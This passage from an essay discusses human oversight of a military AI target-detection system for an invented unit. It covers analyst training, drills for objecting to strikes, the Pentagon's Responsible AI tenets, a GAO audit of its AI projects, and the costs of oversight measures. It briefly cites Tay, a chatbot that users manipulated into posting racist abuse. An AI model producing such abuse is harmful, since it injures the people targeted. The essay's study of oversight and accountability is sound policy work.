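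The essay *Intentionally Ethical AI Experiences* sets out further questions about switching off a system: whether people can do it quickly and safely, who needs to know afterwards, and who loses a service they relied on. It cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist abuse in 2016, as the product of a team that had neither anticipated bad actors nor planned for them. If the launcher detector is switched off, the neighbouring units that receive its alerts need to know at once, or they may take the silence to mean that the roads are clear.

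A checklist also makes it easy to claim safeguards that don't work in practice. Someone can tick "people can override the system" just because the screen has an override button. An entry would be harder to fake if it required evidence, such as the date when an analyst last stopped a strike in an exercise and how long that took. The team should go through the list while it can still change the design, because in the week before fielding everyone involved will want to answer yes.

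### Training people to doubt

Analysts probably need to see the detector make mistakes during training, not just be told that it does. Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked the software's advice more thoroughly. The experiment was small and can't show whether the effect lasts through months of routine work, which is a reason to repeat practice with wrong outputs every month.

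Analysts also need to recognise when the detector is outside its limits. A trainer could show them 40 clips, half with snow, low cloud or another forbidden condition, and ask whether they would rely on the alerts. This is a much harder and more useful test than asking them to recite the limits from memory.

Time for practice without the system is harder to protect, because analysts must work without the detector's help. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. If analysts are similar, they may still recognise a launcher on sight but have forgotten where to look for one. Exercises should therefore make them plan a whole search, not only judge clips that someone else has picked.

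None of this prepares an analyst to contradict a superior. For that, the exercise needs a scripted commander who presses for a strike on a vehicle that the video shows is a crane truck. Testers can record how many analysts object, how long they take and whether they give way when the commander insists. One round gives only a rough estimate. If six of the 12 analysts object, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%. Several rounds would narrow that range and show whether training helps. A questionnaire would be a poor substitute because people may say they would speak up and then not do it.

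Smith holds that leaders establish psychological safety, meaning that people can raise problems without fear for their standing. Commanders do this mostly by how they react to the first few refusals. A commander who reads out the number of nominations per analyst every morning teaches analysts that making more nominations is what counts. Commanders who praise only the refusals that prove correct teach analysts to refuse only when they are certain. It would be better to judge a refusal by what the analyst could see at the time. If the video was too blurred to identify a vehicle, the analyst was right to refuse, even if the vehicle later turned out to be a launcher.

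Refusals should not become a target either, so the planted exercises should score rejected errors and approved launchers together.

### The Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets and the October 2026 audit

The Pentagon has had a policy on much of this since May 2021, when the deputy secretary of defence issued a memorandum with six tenets for Responsible AI:

1. *Governance*: oversight and accountability in the department as a whole and in each of its parts
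2. *Warfighter trust*: training, and testing that includes real-time monitoring and feedback from users
3. *Product and acquisition lifecycle*: management of risk from design through purchase to use
4. *Requirements validation*: responsible AI as part of the formal requirements for a system
5. *Ecosystem*: cooperation with allies, universities and industry
6. *Workforce*: recruitment and training of people who understand all this

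A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that 29 of them were still incomplete by April 2026. The tenets also have limited force. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office explained in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they come from a memo, not a department instruction, although the department has signalled that its staff should implement them.

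Czyz directed GAO's review *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the armed services and several intelligence and combat organisations. Each answered questions about one AI project, and the projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said its requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, while the other seven expected monitoring.

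Any system that finds targets in a war has risks, and a team that has identified some has at least looked for them. The four teams that had identified none may therefore be more worrying, unless their projects were at a very early stage, as Czyz told NPR some were. Not knowing about monitoring is also more excusable in a prototype than in a system that troops already use, but a team that decides on monitoring late may find that its software does not record the necessary data.

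GAO warned that its ten projects cannot represent the whole department. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher, so the survey covered less than 3% of them. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%. The survey shows that some projects have these gaps, but not how common the gaps are.

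The findings about the department's own oversight bodies do not depend on the sample. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to NPR. The council where the department's different parts work together on these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny quotes GAO's warning that the council "is at risk of lapsing again" because it has no charter. Officials from four organisations said that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with.

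The division's parent, the digital and AI office, reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence until August 2025. GAO notes that the office now comes under the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job is to develop new technology. Officials told GAO that the division's task was both to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring and to streamline policy barriers. Those aims can be compatible, but someone who wants to report that a system is not ready should have another office to go to.

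GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both but had carried out neither by 22 October. According to GAO, an older recommendation to set a timeline for fully identifying the department's AI workforce was still open in September 2025, and the department had said it needed more money to carry it out.

### Which oversight measures cost time

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has described military AI as a race in which the national security risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, he called staffing and committee cycles that last months or years unacceptable. The Pentagon's AI strategy from the same month calls for an "AI-first" force.

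If a committee delayed the launcher detector for 12 weeks, the target lists for that period would contain 252 fewer launchers, and some of those launchers would fire on people. The lists would also contain 468 fewer misidentified vehicles, but a commander who confirms every vehicle with a second drone could reasonably conclude that the delay did more harm than good. The council's lapse also gives some support to Hegseth's low opinion of committees.

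Most of the measures described here do not involve a committee, and few delay anything. The figures are estimates for the invented unit.

| Measure | Delay before fielding | Continuing cost | Delay to a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written decision rights | None if the team writes them during testing | Almost none | None, unless someone orders a hold |
| Outside reporting route | None | Minutes for each report | None |
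| Automatic log | None if it is part of the design | An hour a month to test it | None |
| Audits, exercises and incident reviews | None | 45 hours a week | None |
| One shift in ten without the detector | None | About two launchers a week | None |
| Independent tests with planted errors and stop drills | 20 hours of trials, plus preparation | New trials after major updates | None |
| Second analyst for every nomination | None | About five hours a week | At least two minutes |

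Only the independent tests delay fielding, and a unit can shorten the wait by first approving the detector for a few conditions. A second analyst slows down strikes, so commanders should require one only where civilians are likely to be nearby or when the unit has reason to doubt its crew or software.

Some oversight saves time. A shift that knows who can hold a strike does not have to search for that person while the launcher drives away. Under the president's June 2026 memorandum, commanders remain accountable for what they strike, and a commander who trusts the records can act on a good nomination sooner. Understaffing causes delays because project teams with questions have to wait for one of three people. Officials told GAO that better access to staff who know the guidelines would help them use AI responsibly. Filling the seven vacant posts would cost money but would not delay any system.
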